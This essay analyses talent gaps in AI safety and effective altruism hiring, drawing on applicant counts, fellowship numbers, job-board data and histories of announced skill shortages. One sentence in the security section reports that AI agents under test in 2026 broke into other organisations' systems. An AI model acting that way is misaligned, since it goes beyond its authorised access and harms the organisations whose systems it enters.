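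No one had formally checked whether the interviews predicted what employers later did. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not assessed this, but its impression was that the three types were still useful. It suggested looking again in two years.

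## What counts of applicants, training places and vacancies show

Readers can check a count, but they have to trust the employers' impressions reported in an interview study. The argument about AI safety uses four counts: applicants per post, the share of applicants a programme accepts, training places for each type of role, and the time it takes to fill a vacancy. Any of them can suggest a false shortage or hide a real one.

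### How each count can mislead

The number of applicants for one post overstates the surplus of people, because the same people apply for many posts. If 500 people each apply for the same ten jobs, every employer receives 500 applications, although there are only 50 people for each job.

The number also doesn't show how many applicants could do the work. Suppose an organisation gets 500 applications for a programme manager post. Of the applicants, 100 have run a programme before, ten of those 100 also know AI safety well, and two of those ten strongly share the organisation's aims. If one of the two accepts another offer and the other can't move to the right city, the post stays empty.

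If the employer had been willing to teach a new hire about AI safety, it would have had 20 candidates instead of two. So the hiring round could mean that suitable people are scarce or that the employer set an unnecessary requirement.

Repeat applications distort acceptance rates too. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five fellowships, and each fellowship has 50 places. Every fellowship accepts 5% of its applicants, yet a quarter of the people get in somewhere. A programme that advertises more widely will also accept a smaller share, even if nobody's abilities have changed.

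Counts of training places show what a field is preparing people to do, but they are evidence of a shortage only when compared with the number of jobs available. A railway that trains eight ticket sellers for every fireman may have the balance right if it employs them in that ratio. Some workers, such as accountants, don't need a training place in AI safety because they trained elsewhere.

The time it takes to fill a vacancy comes closest to measuring a shortage. But it also depends on pay and on how fussy or slow the employer is, and some vacancies disappear before anyone suitable is found. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that when an organisation can't find a leader, a researcher may take over out of duty, so outsiders see no vacancy. Its evidence on long searches for leaders is anecdotal.

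A list of jobs open on a given day also over-represents jobs that take longer to fill. Suppose an employer hires twelve junior people a year, taking one month to fill each post, and four senior people, taking six months each. On an average day it has one junior vacancy and two senior ones, so senior posts make up two-thirds of its vacancies but only a quarter of its hires.

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title. About four jobs (6%) were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or that the advertisement asked for no more than two years' experience. Senior jobs may be overrepresented partly because they take longer to fill. But the count also misses many senior posts because, according to the snapshot,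 employers never advertise them. Even so, about four junior openings is very few compared with the thousands of people now going through training programmes.

### Eight research places for every other place

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation claimed that competent generalists were one of the largest talent gaps in AI safety. They meant programme managers, field-builders, grantmakers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders, who are nearly all generalist operators in the sense used here. Their main figures were for training places. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other programmes to train around 300.

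The larger figure is a forecast from a separate analysis that combined public and private information and extrapolated from actual numbers up to late 2024. The smaller figure comes mostly from public data.

The two categories also do not cleanly separate researchers from generalists. The research group includes fellowships in AI policy. The other group includes two programmes that place people in American and European policy, as well as training for journalists, communicators, entrepreneurs and organisers of university groups. Few of the 300 were learning to run an organisation. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing programmes led to only 5–10 hires a year in field-building, which suggests a much bigger imbalance than the headline figures do.

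Whether the imbalance amounts to a shortage depends on how many people of each kind the field employs or wants to employ. Kairos and Constellation thought that a few thousand people did research in AI safety and a few hundred did other work. If so, training places are divided in roughly the same way as existing jobs, and the ratio alone is not evidence of a shortage.

Vacancies show a different pattern. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also sorts 3,654 AI safety and security jobs from the 80,000 Hours job board, listed between March 2023 and March 2026, by the skills that the charity had attached to each.

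| Count | Research | Other work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship places expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | About 300 | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| People in the field | A few thousand | A few hundred | Perhaps 10 to 1 |
| Listed jobs, 2023–26 | 1,571 needing research skills | About 554 needing operations skills | 3 to 1 |

The 554 is an estimate, because 80,000 Hours counted strategy as part of operations until mid-2024. There were also 512 jobs that needed management skills, some of which are among the 554. On this comparison, research makes up a considerably larger share of training places than of advertised jobs, which supports Kairos and Constellation better than their own ratio does.

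It is still weak support. Many operations jobs are in areas such as finance, where employers can hire outsiders, so these jobs don't need a matching fellowship. One advertisement may also cover several hires. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it considers valuable, so the counts partly reflect its judgement.

Kairos and Constellation also reported that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract between none and five, despite hundreds of applications. To count as qualified, an applicant had to share the organisation's aims strongly, know a fair amount about AI safety and be generally competent. This matches the example of the 500 applicants, though the evidence is anecdotal. They named no organisations because they had not asked for permission to disclose the results of recent hiring rounds.

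A footnote narrows the comparison further by limiting the non-research posts to those that required more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. This excludes the jobs that an experienced outsider could do on arrival, for which qualified applicants should be easiest to find. The figures may be right for programme managers at small AI safety organisations, but they can't show a general shortage of people who can run things.

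Kairos and Constellation were promoting a residency for generalists, and Kairos was itself short of staff. In an update on its first two years, Kairos reported that it had doubled in size in six months, planned to double again in the next six, and was hiring for ten roles. Such an employer knows from experience how hard generalists are to find, but would also benefit from there being more of them. However, Kairos also runs SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field, so it could equally have benefited from announcing a shortage of researchers.

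Kairos and Constellation said that generalists were harder to find than researchers, and that additional researchers were adding less than before, especially those outside the top 10%. They deliberately avoided saying that generalists matter more, so their claim was more limited than many readers thought. Their argument is the one about diminishing returns with the roles reversed, because researchers are now the plentiful group.

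### The view from the rejected applications

Many of the objections came from people who thought they were the missing generalists. One had spent more than 12 years building organisations from scratch, including their legal structure, compliance and governance. Employers hiring for jobs building infrastructure had repeatedly rejected this person's CV because it showed no background in AI safety. Another experienced professional said that going into corporate AI governance would be easier and would probably pay better. A third reader suspected that many capable people didn't know what evidence employers wanted, whether public writing, volunteering or a side project.

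In a partial reply, one of the post's authors said he had the impression that employers already advertised most of these vacancies on job boards and LinkedIn, and that most applicants didn't meet the criteria. In his experience, newcomers could take months to learn enough to do a small organisation's core work, and often never did, so hiring them was expensive and risky.

The interviews left this disagreement about weeks and months open, and counts of applicants can't resolve it because they show how many people an employer rejected but not how well those people would have done the job.

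About 1,500 people applied for the new residency, according to a comment correcting another reader's figure of 6,000. The programme had planned for 15–30 places, enough for only 1–2% of applicants. People who want to do generalist work in AI safety are evidently not rare. In a separate discussion, someone who works in communications argued that if demand for generalists were really so high, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and that people should instead say the field lacks *highly skilled* generalists.

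That wording fits the evidence better than "generalists" does, but it makes the gap sound like a matter of people's ability. A lack of training places may also have caused it, because a field that trains very few operators will have few applicants who are ready for the work.

### Programmes that select for research

Christopher Clay made a related argument in August 2025. He had completed a selective fellowship for school-leavers, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other programmes. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, he concluded that AI safety training focused too heavily on researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for other kinds of work. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

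Clay counted three full-time fellowships. Eight months later, Kairos and Constellation counted seven, but their list included incubators for entrepreneurs and support for university organisers, so the two counts don't necessarily show that provision had doubled.

Clay thought the emphasis on research had three effects. The first was to filter out people whose best skill was something else. Someone better than 94% of applicants at research would miss a fellowship that takes the top 5%, even if they were better than 99% of them at advocacy or government work. Many people now running organisations first had to get in as researchers, so running organisations may be only their second-best skill.

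Newcomers also learn from fellowships what the community thinks they should do. According to Clay, thousands apply for research places and very few write to organisations to propose other work. Lastly, a fellowship gives researchers a convenient way to prove that they care about AI safety. He imagined two candidates for a senior management post. One had completed MATS and been promoted to research manager, while the other had a business degree and years of experience managing people at a technology company. He expected employers to see the first as more committed, even though the fellowship was an ordinary step in a researcher's career.

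A reader who had done a lot of hiring would also choose the first candidate, but for another reason. He said he could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, as he had done before, but couldn't teach the other candidate enough about the technology to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. He had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and they all dropped out. If these two readers are right, a training system that starts with research may be a sensible way to produce research managers, though it would be a poor way to produce heads of operations.

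Another comment suggested that organisations don't train more juniors in operations because bad operations work can damage the whole organisation, whereas bad research by a trainee usually does little harm beyond wasting a mentor's time. Clay said employers had told him they were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff. The risk of such damage would keep training places for operators scarce even if everyone agreed that they were needed.

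### Who gets in, and where they go

Research fellowships are hard to get into too. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its writer's own then-unpublished research. Many also accept fewer people than they have room for, so lack of space can't be the only reason they turn people away. Either they can't find enough applicants who meet their standard, or they fail to recognise those who do.

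The second explanation is plausible. Some programmes receive thousands of applications for each intake, and their staff have little time for each one. Even the best ways of assessing candidates predict later performance only moderately well. Programmes that look similar may also want different people, so a candidate one programme rejects could suit another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes should share promising applications, or at least tell candidates when they narrowly miss a place.

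MATS reports that 80% of those who got in and took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an AI safety organisation. Clay found about the same 80% figure in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, a study of 647 people from nine fellowships. But he produced the study quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety work, and he described its results as directional.

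His sample contains only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field had less reason to mention it. If half of all alumni mentioned it, and 80% of that half but only 40% of the other half were still in AI safety, the true share still in the field would be 60%. MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but the 123 replies came disproportionately from people who had stayed involved or done well.

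The 80% figure can't apply to every fellowship in the forecast for 2026, at least not for long. If 80% of 2,000–2,500 fellows took jobs in AI safety, the field would gain 1,600–2,000 people in one year, when it has perhaps a few thousand researchers in total. Some fellows are students who will go back to university, and some will do a second fellowship. Others will presumably have to find work elsewhere.

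A high placement rate also doesn't show that the training helped people find jobs. Someone selected from a hundred applicants might well have found a job without it. Clay described the training's effect as the "golden egg" among the questions his data might help to answer, and asked for ideas about how to measure it.

### Whether a research fellow is a specialist

The number of people in fellowships is weaker evidence against a lasting shortage of specialists than it may seem. Thousands of people are training for research, which is specialist work, but a fellowship usually lasts a few months. If 2,500 people each trained full-time for three months, they would complete 625 years of training in total, enough to give 125 people five years each.

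The calculation is unfair to programmes that choose people who already have the skill. Clay notes that some fellowships look for experienced researchers, such as people with doctorates, while others welcome newcomers. Counts of fellows combine people who finish as specialists with people who don't. A physicist who spends three months learning about AI safety may leave as a specialist, because she already had the skill that takes longest to learn. A second-year student on the same programme is still a generalist researcher at the end, though she has a better idea of what to specialise in.

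In Clay's data, 72 of the 647 fellows (11%) went on to do another fellowship, although he had chosen programmes that he believed could lead straight to a job. The share was 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS. Clay considered this inefficient. A reader replied that one person might need three months to change careers and another six, in which case a second fellowship just gives the slower person more training time. Some fellows may also be waiting for a job, since organisations advertise few junior posts.

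Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of places also exceeds the number of people who fill them. At least 139 people in Clay's sample, or 21.5%, did two or more. At that rate, 2,500 places would go to no more than about 2,060 different people in the long run. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles.

Whether fellows later become specialists depends on the senior researchers who supervise them. In late 2025, MATS heard that there were too few of these researchers. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each intake, so even a short fellowship takes up a lot of experienced researchers' attention.

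In Kairos and Constellation's comparison, most of the 2,500 research fellows are starting their research careers, while the generalists whom employers say they can't find are people who can already run a programme. A shortage of experienced operators alongside a surplus of new researchers doesn't show that operators are scarcer than researchers of the same seniority. Showing that would require counting qualified applicants for head of operations and head of research roles at the same organisations.

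### How many people, and how much money

Most of these ratios would be more informative with a good estimate of how many people work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found none for 2026 and cites Todd's 2023 estimate as the latest reliable one. It also lists other questions without reliable published answers, including whether incubators struggle to find promising founders, whether there are enough leaders, and what foundations other than Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) need. It found almost nothing public on hiring by policy organisations, which is a large gap because leaders ranked policy experts first among the community's needs in 2018.

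An older estimate compares money with people across effective altruism as a whole. In 2021, 80,000 Hours published Todd's rough estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement and that it had about 7,400 active members. He thought the money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, but the number of people by only 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020.

He illustrated the effect with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that donors employ 30% of the members at a cost of $100,000 each, and that they can spend 2% of their capital every year for ever. In 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, salaries would cost $75 million and the capital would provide $200 million, leaving $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. In 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 people, the unspent sum would be $775 million a year.

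Todd warned that he had estimated most of this off the top of his head, and that one large source, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could easily lose 80% of its value. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. If that removed about $20 billion, the same calculation would leave $375 million unspent, less than half the earlier figure but three times the 2015 figure.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Todd concluded from it, much as he had in 2020, that plentiful money makes grantmakers and people who can run big projects scarcer. Claims of a shortage of such people therefore predate the recent boom in research fellowships.

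Julian Hazell, who has worked as a grantmaker, estimated that 30–60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people distribute $300 million, each handles nearly $7 million on average. Hazell said that teams were so stretched that they missed promising opportunities. Yet Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. Foundations often hire people early in their careers for these posts, and Hazell joined what is now Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school.

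## What happened after particular skills were declared scarce

A count taken in one year can't show whether a shortage lasts. If long training is what keeps people scarce, shortages of skills that take months to learn should end within a year or two of being announced, while shortages of skills that take years to learn should last much longer. Effective altruists announced shortages of generalist researchers, operations staff, policy experts and information security specialists between 2015 and 2019, long enough ago to check this prediction.

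### Operations staff, scarce twice

Todd and Duda (2018), in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, argued that operations management was among the most valuable work in the movement. 80,000 Hours gave several reasons for the shortage, none of them about how long the work takes to learn. Colleagues notice operations work mainly when it goes wrong, its benefits are indirect, and effective altruism tends to attract researchers, philosophers and software engineers. A forum post, *Operations is really demanding*, repeats these reasons.

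The Centre for Effective Altruism ran an event that spring for people interested in operations. 80,000 Hours also interviewed Tara Mac Aulay, an experienced operations manager who had once cooked in a fast-food restaurant. Part of the interview, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, covered what 80,000 Hours' own article had got wrong.

Around 2020, the charity added a note to the article saying that more effective altruists had become interested in operations, employers seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the community, and several hiring rounds had succeeded. Fewer jobs were open, and competition for them had increased. This is roughly what the prediction implies for a field where a capable graduate can learn a junior job in months.

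One recruiter, who had hired operations staff for two fully remote organisations, doubted that such staff had ever been scarce. Around 2018 he saw two or three highly skilled candidates per hiring round, and a few years later about ten. He suspected that the employers who struggled were those who insisted on San Francisco, Oxford or London, where operations salaries were low for the cost of living. If so, location and pay caused some of the shortage, and employers could have fixed that part by hiring remotely or paying more, without training anybody.

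By about the start of 2022, others thought the shortage had returned. Someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy could easily name more than ten organisations or projects struggling to find skilled operations staff who shared their aims. An 80,000 Hours employee also thought the gap had probably grown again after easing by early 2020. A person who had spent two years in operations at an academic AI safety centre rated the need for different roles from 0 to 10, giving chiefs of staff 9 and managers 8. Students who could help with a project or event got 5 because there were plenty of them.

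The recruiter for the remote organisations replied that people seemed to be describing a lack of founders and executives, roles he wouldn't have called operations. He accepted that such people were hard to find, but in his experience good junior staff were not, if an employer was willing to train them a little.

By 2026, most descriptions of the shortage used his terms. 80,000 Hours' career review from that year, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, draws on two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. Employers in both found senior management and operations posts the hardest to fill, including chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. Demand was also growing, with at least one nonprofit planning to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

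According to 80,000 Hours, employers want these people to know about AI safety already, partly because senior staff make decisions that depend on unusual beliefs, such as how soon AI might transform the world. The charity also noticed that the best candidates tend to be later in their careers, with less time to learn about the field through courses and conferences.

### Six months of trying to get in

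*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described the same market from an applicant's side. Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. She defined a generalist as a specialist in any field except research and policy, which is close to the opposite of what effective altruists meant by the word ten years earlier.

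Marais took an introductory course on effective altruism and volunteered for two AI safety organisations. For one, she interviewed users and redesigned an events page. For the other, she rebranded and rebuilt the website and set up a database of signatures. Two career-advice services told her that the field needed her skills, though she rarely saw openings for them on job boards. After six months of treating her paid work as a side project, she had some promising leads but no paid contract in AI safety.

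She spent hardly any of this time learning web design and the rest acquiring context and trying to prove that she cared, so learning a skill can take much less time than getting work that uses it. Her volunteering may also have hidden some demand, because two organisations got an experienced designer's work without advertising a vacancy or having to find out what they would have paid for a designer.

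Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public, but she doubted this was a good use of time for someone in operations. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, shared her doubt. He thought applicants should show success at the work they wanted to do, though he admitted that this can be hard in generalist roles.

West also explained why it is hard to advertise for "highly skilled generalists". He expected that putting "senior" in the title would deter talented young people from applying. Requiring very similar experience would exclude others who could do the work. Asking applicants whether they were highly skilled would mostly test their confidence, and asking trusted contacts for referrals would keep him hiring from his own circle. *AI safety is maturing*, one of the two interview studies by career-changers, reports that applicants can now produce applications so easily with AI that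 employers learn little from how many people apply or how well they write.

Some readers had similar experiences. One knew professionals who had spent months volunteering and studying before giving up, and said her own mentor was leaving the field to earn an income. She wondered whether the system was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. Another, with more than 20 years in communications, had heard that the field needed her skills but had seen no sign of a shortage. She suggested there might be too few organisations to employ everybody who could help.

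Accounts like these may be unrepresentative, because a designer who found paid work within two weeks would be less likely to post about it. But Marais's case still suggests that a skill people can learn quickly may not stay scarce, because web development had once been declared scarce in effective altruism.

### Twenty applications for generalist posts

In 2015, Todd named generalist researchers among the people organisations lacked, and in 2017 leaders ranked them joint second. In early 2019, a recent medical graduate published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym. The graduate had applied for 20 positions in a year and received no offers.

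The graduate had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The 20 applications took nearly 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of them included any pay. The longest took 50 hours and ended after the second work test.

About half of the positions were for research or grantmaking. Most of the others were in operations or management, including three posts managing academic projects, one as a chief of staff and one as head of research operations. So less than a year after 80,000 Hours had called operations one of the movement's biggest bottlenecks, an able newcomer could apply for about ten such jobs and get none of them. (The total of 20 flatters the competition a little, because the applicant withdrew from three processes and one employer decided not to hire at all.)

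The graduate had applied so often partly because talk of talent gaps had made it seem easy to get a job. 80,000 Hours also sent emails about jobs at effective altruist organisations but never about one in biosecurity, which the graduate considered roughly as valuable. Getting a job at one of these organisations also felt like reaching the goal, whereas biosecurity or a master's degree in machine learning meant several more years of preparation.

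Other applicants replied with their own figures. One had spent at least 220 hours changing career in 2018 and got a place on a research programme at Oxford. They had the time because they had savings of more than $10,000 and parents they could move back in with, and they thought the community was losing people who had neither. Another had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months and said the process had worsened their depression and anxiety.

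A third applicant had founded two local groups and attended the operations event in 2018. The event led to most of their job applications. Several employers passed their name or interview notes to others, which saved everybody time. After about 70 hours of applications and a paid trial of a week and a half, they got a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The person who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round for research analysts was sorry but not surprised. He had turned down many applicants with impressive records, and concluded that the talent pool was strong but that his organisation had little ability to use it.

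Some people also reasonably objected that this experience wasn't unique to effective altruism. Scientists with doctorates often apply for dozens of jobs, and some apply for more than 50 professorships, which can easily take over 100 hours. The comparison makes the experience less scandalous, but it doesn't suggest a shortage of applicants.

One reader wondered whether the surplus of applicants was temporary, and could imagine employers running out of candidates within a few years. There is little sign that they did. The titles of later forum posts linking to the account give a rough record. In November 2021 somebody asked whether it was "no longer hard" to get such a job, but posts from 2024 and 2025 again offered advice to people whom every employer had rejected. According to Kairos and Constellation, research jobs in AI safety often drew dozens of qualified applicants in 2026. These jobs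 are in one field and are often for people with more technical training than the medical graduate had, so they are only a partial guide to the market for generalist researchers.

### Policy experts, and people who can find one

Government and policy expertise ranked first among the community's needs in 2018. Around 2023, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on reducing biological risks, advised effective altruists to supply it by becoming experts in something specific and boring. He thought too many of them imagined policy work as designing new United Nations bodies or applying abstract game theory. One of the most successful people he had met in biosecurity had started by getting very good at analysing obscure government budgets.

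He suggested subjects including legal liability, the rules companies follow when checking their customers, and how large American bills renewed every year or so get amended. He occasionally had a chance to send ideas to people in Washington. They needed to know which agency should ask which other agency to change which requirement, so it was no use telling them only that disease monitoring should improve.

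One item on his list shows what an expert can add. He had asked whether companies could patent a dangerous technology to stop others from using it. A reader with knowledge of American patent law replied that this would be a terrible idea, because the inventor has to publish a full description, from which anyone could learn the technology, in return for at most 20 years' protection.

The same reader thought that an American lawyer or a dedicated law student could answer each of Snyder-Beattie's questions in a week to six months. That weakens the case for spending years on any one of them. A community that needs an answer once can hire a lawyer or find a law school clinic that will help for free. It needs its own expert when new questions keep arising, or when it doesn't yet know what to ask.

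An economist disagreed with the advice more directly, citing the example of Michael Webb. As a doctoral student, Webb studied whether new ideas are getting harder to find, a very abstract question, and this work led to senior roles in the British government and at DeepMind. The economist also noted that abstract ideas have long influenced policy, such as the economic theory behind Europe's carbon market. But the economist guessed that it is easier to do bad strategy research than to get really good at something narrow and important, and expected this to be much less of a problem at organisations with a record of good research, such as universities. The economist's examples are all successes, and there are probably more abstract theses that nobody in government read.

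Several people who had worked in policy replied. One recommended getting a policy job, because an employee soon learns what everyone in the office already knows and which questions remain open. In her experience, knowing a lot about a specific topic had little to do with who got hired. Another thought that policymakers mostly need broad skills, and that narrow expertise suits outsiders who advise them.

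A psychologist argued for a third kind of person, who carries knowledge between policy specialists and effective altruists who think about broad strategy. This role requires social skill, respect for experts and the ability to learn a new area quickly. He suggested spending a few years in government or a think tank, long enough to learn how it works without absorbing all its assumptions. Such people have the broad knowledge of a generalist but, like specialists, take years to train.

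People in Washington also disagree about whether to specialize. An essay in *Foreign Policy* on how to succeed in the American foreign policy establishment advised students to develop deep expertise in one important area once they start working. *On the value of foxlike thinking* argues for sampling widely. It was written by a political scientist who found that academic journals rewarded people for going deeply into one narrow question.

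Horizon, which runs a fellowship that places people with knowledge of technology in American policy jobs, publishes advice closer to the psychologist's. In Horizon Launchpad's *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute*, one contributor recalled a former congressional fellow's view that a staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise", not to be the expert. Nobody can know everything relevant to AI policy, but a staffer can know enough to see what is missing and whom to ask. In Horizon Launchpad's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a think tank, similarly said that being a translator often gives people more influence than being an expert.

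Placement fellowships can help people get a first job sooner, but fellows still have to learn how an office works by working in it. As with research fellowships, the number of people placed doesn't show how many would have found such jobs anyway. Demand for policy expertise has continued. Leaders still rated it highly in 2024, and in late 2025 people hiring in AI governance told MATS that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works.

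### Security specialists

*Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019) called for effective altruists to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR) by training in information security, which means keeping unauthorised people out of computer systems and data. Zabel and Muehlhauser, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, feared that governments or criminals would steal advanced AI systems, and that an AI company afraid of theft would rush its work instead of testing it. Research on biological weapons also needed protection, since a list of weaknesses in a country's defences is useful to an attacker.

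Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 and had not found one. There were plenty of security experts, so a lack of trained people can't fully explain the failed search. The best could earn six or seven figures running large teams at technology companies, and a job advising small charities would do little for their careers. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and it was wary of giving a stranger access to its grantees' secrets.

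A reader who had hired security consultants at $200 an hour or more found it no harder than other hiring. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted someone for a different job, which was to anticipate attacks by governments on unusual targets and devise partly new defences.

Most announcements of a talent gap are vague about its size, but Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was demand for about 3–15 people in 2019. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 people within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75. They were unsure what the training would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed. Still, people who failed to find a job reducing catastrophic risks could expect a lucrative career elsewhere, which makes this training much less risky than most long training.

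At least one reader acted at once and was about to start a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. Ladish and Heim renewed the call in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, when Ladish was working on security at the AI company Anthropic. In 2023, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, and AI safety experts ranked security specialists first among the groups they wanted the field to reach.

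The appeals may have worked too well. The mentor who wrote *We need non-cybersecurity people too* had spent years advising effective altruists on careers in computing. At first they were often relieved to hear that they didn't need to retrain as machine learning researchers. After security became a popular cause, they began asking how to retrain in security. The mentor wrote that an oversupply of security specialists would not be ideal and that AI safety also needed other technology and infrastructure specialists, who could improve security too. This resembles the start of the overshoot in the cobweb model, although people asking for advice is far from a surplus of trained specialists.

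In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' systems. These break-ins make the need for defenders easier to explain, but they don't show how many security jobs AI safety organisations are trying to fill or what salaries they offer. The best sign of current demand is from April 2026, when Kairos and Constellation included senior operations people with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity among the hardest to hire.

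### Whether the slow gaps lasted longer

| Skill | Announced | Time to learn | What followed | Latest signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, junior | 2018 | Months | Crowded by about 2020 | Many applicants in 2026 |
| Operations, senior | 2018 | Years | Scarce around 2022 | Among the hardest posts to fill in 2026 |
| Generalist research, junior | 2015–17 | Months to start | Crowded by 2019 | Probably still crowded |
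| Policy | 2017–18 | Years | Still wanted in 2023 | Still wanted in late 2025 |
| Information security | 2018–19 | Years, fewer for engineers | More appeals in 2022 and 2023 | Still wanted in 2026 |

The pattern fits the prediction fairly well. The junior gaps closed in about two to four years, a little more slowly than predicted, and the others lasted at least seven. But length of training explains less of this than the table suggests. Employers' requirements, low pay and a shortage of managers also contributed, and a designer who already had the skill spent six months without finding a contract.

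Demand changed as well as supply. Operations skills became scarce again around 2022 because organisations were growing and new projects were starting. A shortage can last for years while hundreds of people train, if employers create jobs as fast as trainees arrive. This may be why the policy and security shortages lasted, in which case their duration is weak evidence of how slowly people learn those skills.

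The labels are also a problem because their meaning can shift. In 2018, "operations" covered everything from booking rooms to running an institute. Once enough junior staff had arrived, people kept using the word for the posts that were still hard to fill, most of which were senior. Almost any broad skill includes some work that newcomers can do and some that they can't, so this narrowing would produce the predicted pattern nearly every time.

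Four histories would be weak evidence even without these difficulties. If each had an even chance of fitting the prediction by luck, all four would fit one time in sixteen. The four are also among the best-known cases, and people remember an announced shortage longer when others keep repeating the announcement. A slow skill that was called scarce in 2016 and never mentioned again would count against the prediction, but nobody is likely to write its history. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy made several of the announcements and also supplied much of the evidence about what happened next.

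Forecasts would provide a better test. Zabel and Muehlhauser's ten-year forecast ends in 2029. Someone could then count the security jobs at organisations that work on catastrophic risks and check how long each took to fill.

### Aiming at a gap that moves

The forum reader who thought 80,000 Hours' recommendations would almost certainly be out of date by the time anyone could follow them had seen the advice change. By his account, which he admitted was a caricature, the charity told people in 2015 to become software developers or management consultants and donate their pay, and treated philosophy and history as low priorities. A few years later, he recalled, it discouraged consulting and recommended research, so people who had followed the earlier advice and become consultants seemed to have chosen wrongly.

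Someone on 80,000 Hours' side replied that the advice on consulting and donating had changed mostly for reasons other than a failure to foresee who would join. That may be true, but it doesn't help the consultant, who still has the wrong skill.

The four histories support the objection for skills that are quick to learn, though people lose little by missing those gaps. Somebody who read the operations article in March 2018 and spent six months learning the work would have had more than a year before competition increased. If they had waited until 2020, they would have found the gap closed but lost only months. For policy and security, the histories are evidence against the objection. A reader who began five years of training in either field in 2018 would have finished in 2023, when employers and experts were still asking for people in both.

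The riskiest skills to train for are those that take two or three years to learn and that employers may stop wanting before then. Iterators' skills may be an example, if AI takes over routine experiments, as many employers told MATS they expected.

People can also acquire scarce skills without planning to. An effective altruist who took a junior operations job in 2018, stayed through the crowded years and was promoted once or twice would by 2026 have eight years' experience and plenty of context, the combination employers now say they can't find. She could have done this without predicting the market, as long as her employer had a senior post to promote her into.

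## What research on scientists and firms shows

Surveys, interviews and histories of announced gaps rarely compare people who specialised with similar people who didn't, so they can't show how the operations assistant of 2018 would have fared if she had trained as a virologist. Researchers who study scientists and firms have better comparisons, from experiments and from events that changed one group's circumstances but not another's. They weren't studying effective altruists, so a result from a large profession may not hold in a small field that recruits people who share its aims.

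### When a field speeds up

For decades, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West, and their government restricted what they could publish abroad. They got further ahead in some branches of mathematics than in others, so when the country opened up around 1990, Western mathematicians suddenly had many new results to build on in some branches and few in others. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

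In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used this event to compare specialists with generalists among non-Soviet mathematicians who had published at least four papers in the 1980s. They measured how widely each person had published across 33 branches of theoretical mathematics. Their index is 1 minus the square root of the sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each branch. Someone who published in only one branch scores 0, and someone who split their papers equally between two scores about 0.29. They classed those who scored 0 as specialists and the top 10%, who all scored above 0.29, as generalists. This gave 6,358 people, and they tracked their publications until 2000.

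The table shows each group's output after 1989, as implied by the study's estimates. The figures count each paper's later citations and adjust for what the group produced before. The output of generalists in the slower branches is set at 100.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Slower branches | 100 | 78 |
| Faster branches | 63 | 90 |

In the slower branches of mathematics, generalists did better, perhaps because they could borrow ideas from elsewhere when local ones ran out. In the faster branches, specialists did better, perhaps because they understood new results sooner, but their lead came mainly from the generalists' low output. Specialists produced about 16% more in faster branches than in slower ones, while generalists produced 37% less and had about a third fewer collaborators. The pattern held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so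 competition with them for jobs is unlikely to explain it.

Because AI safety changes quickly, the study seems to favour narrow researchers in that field, but it compares people who were already trained. Its generalists were mathematicians who had published in at least two branches, and no capable graduate could have replaced them within a few months. Nearly everyone in the sample was therefore a specialist by the definition used for the boiler repairer. The study is relevant to how narrow a trained researcher should be, but much less relevant to whether an untrained one should spend five years training, and not relevant to people who run organisations.

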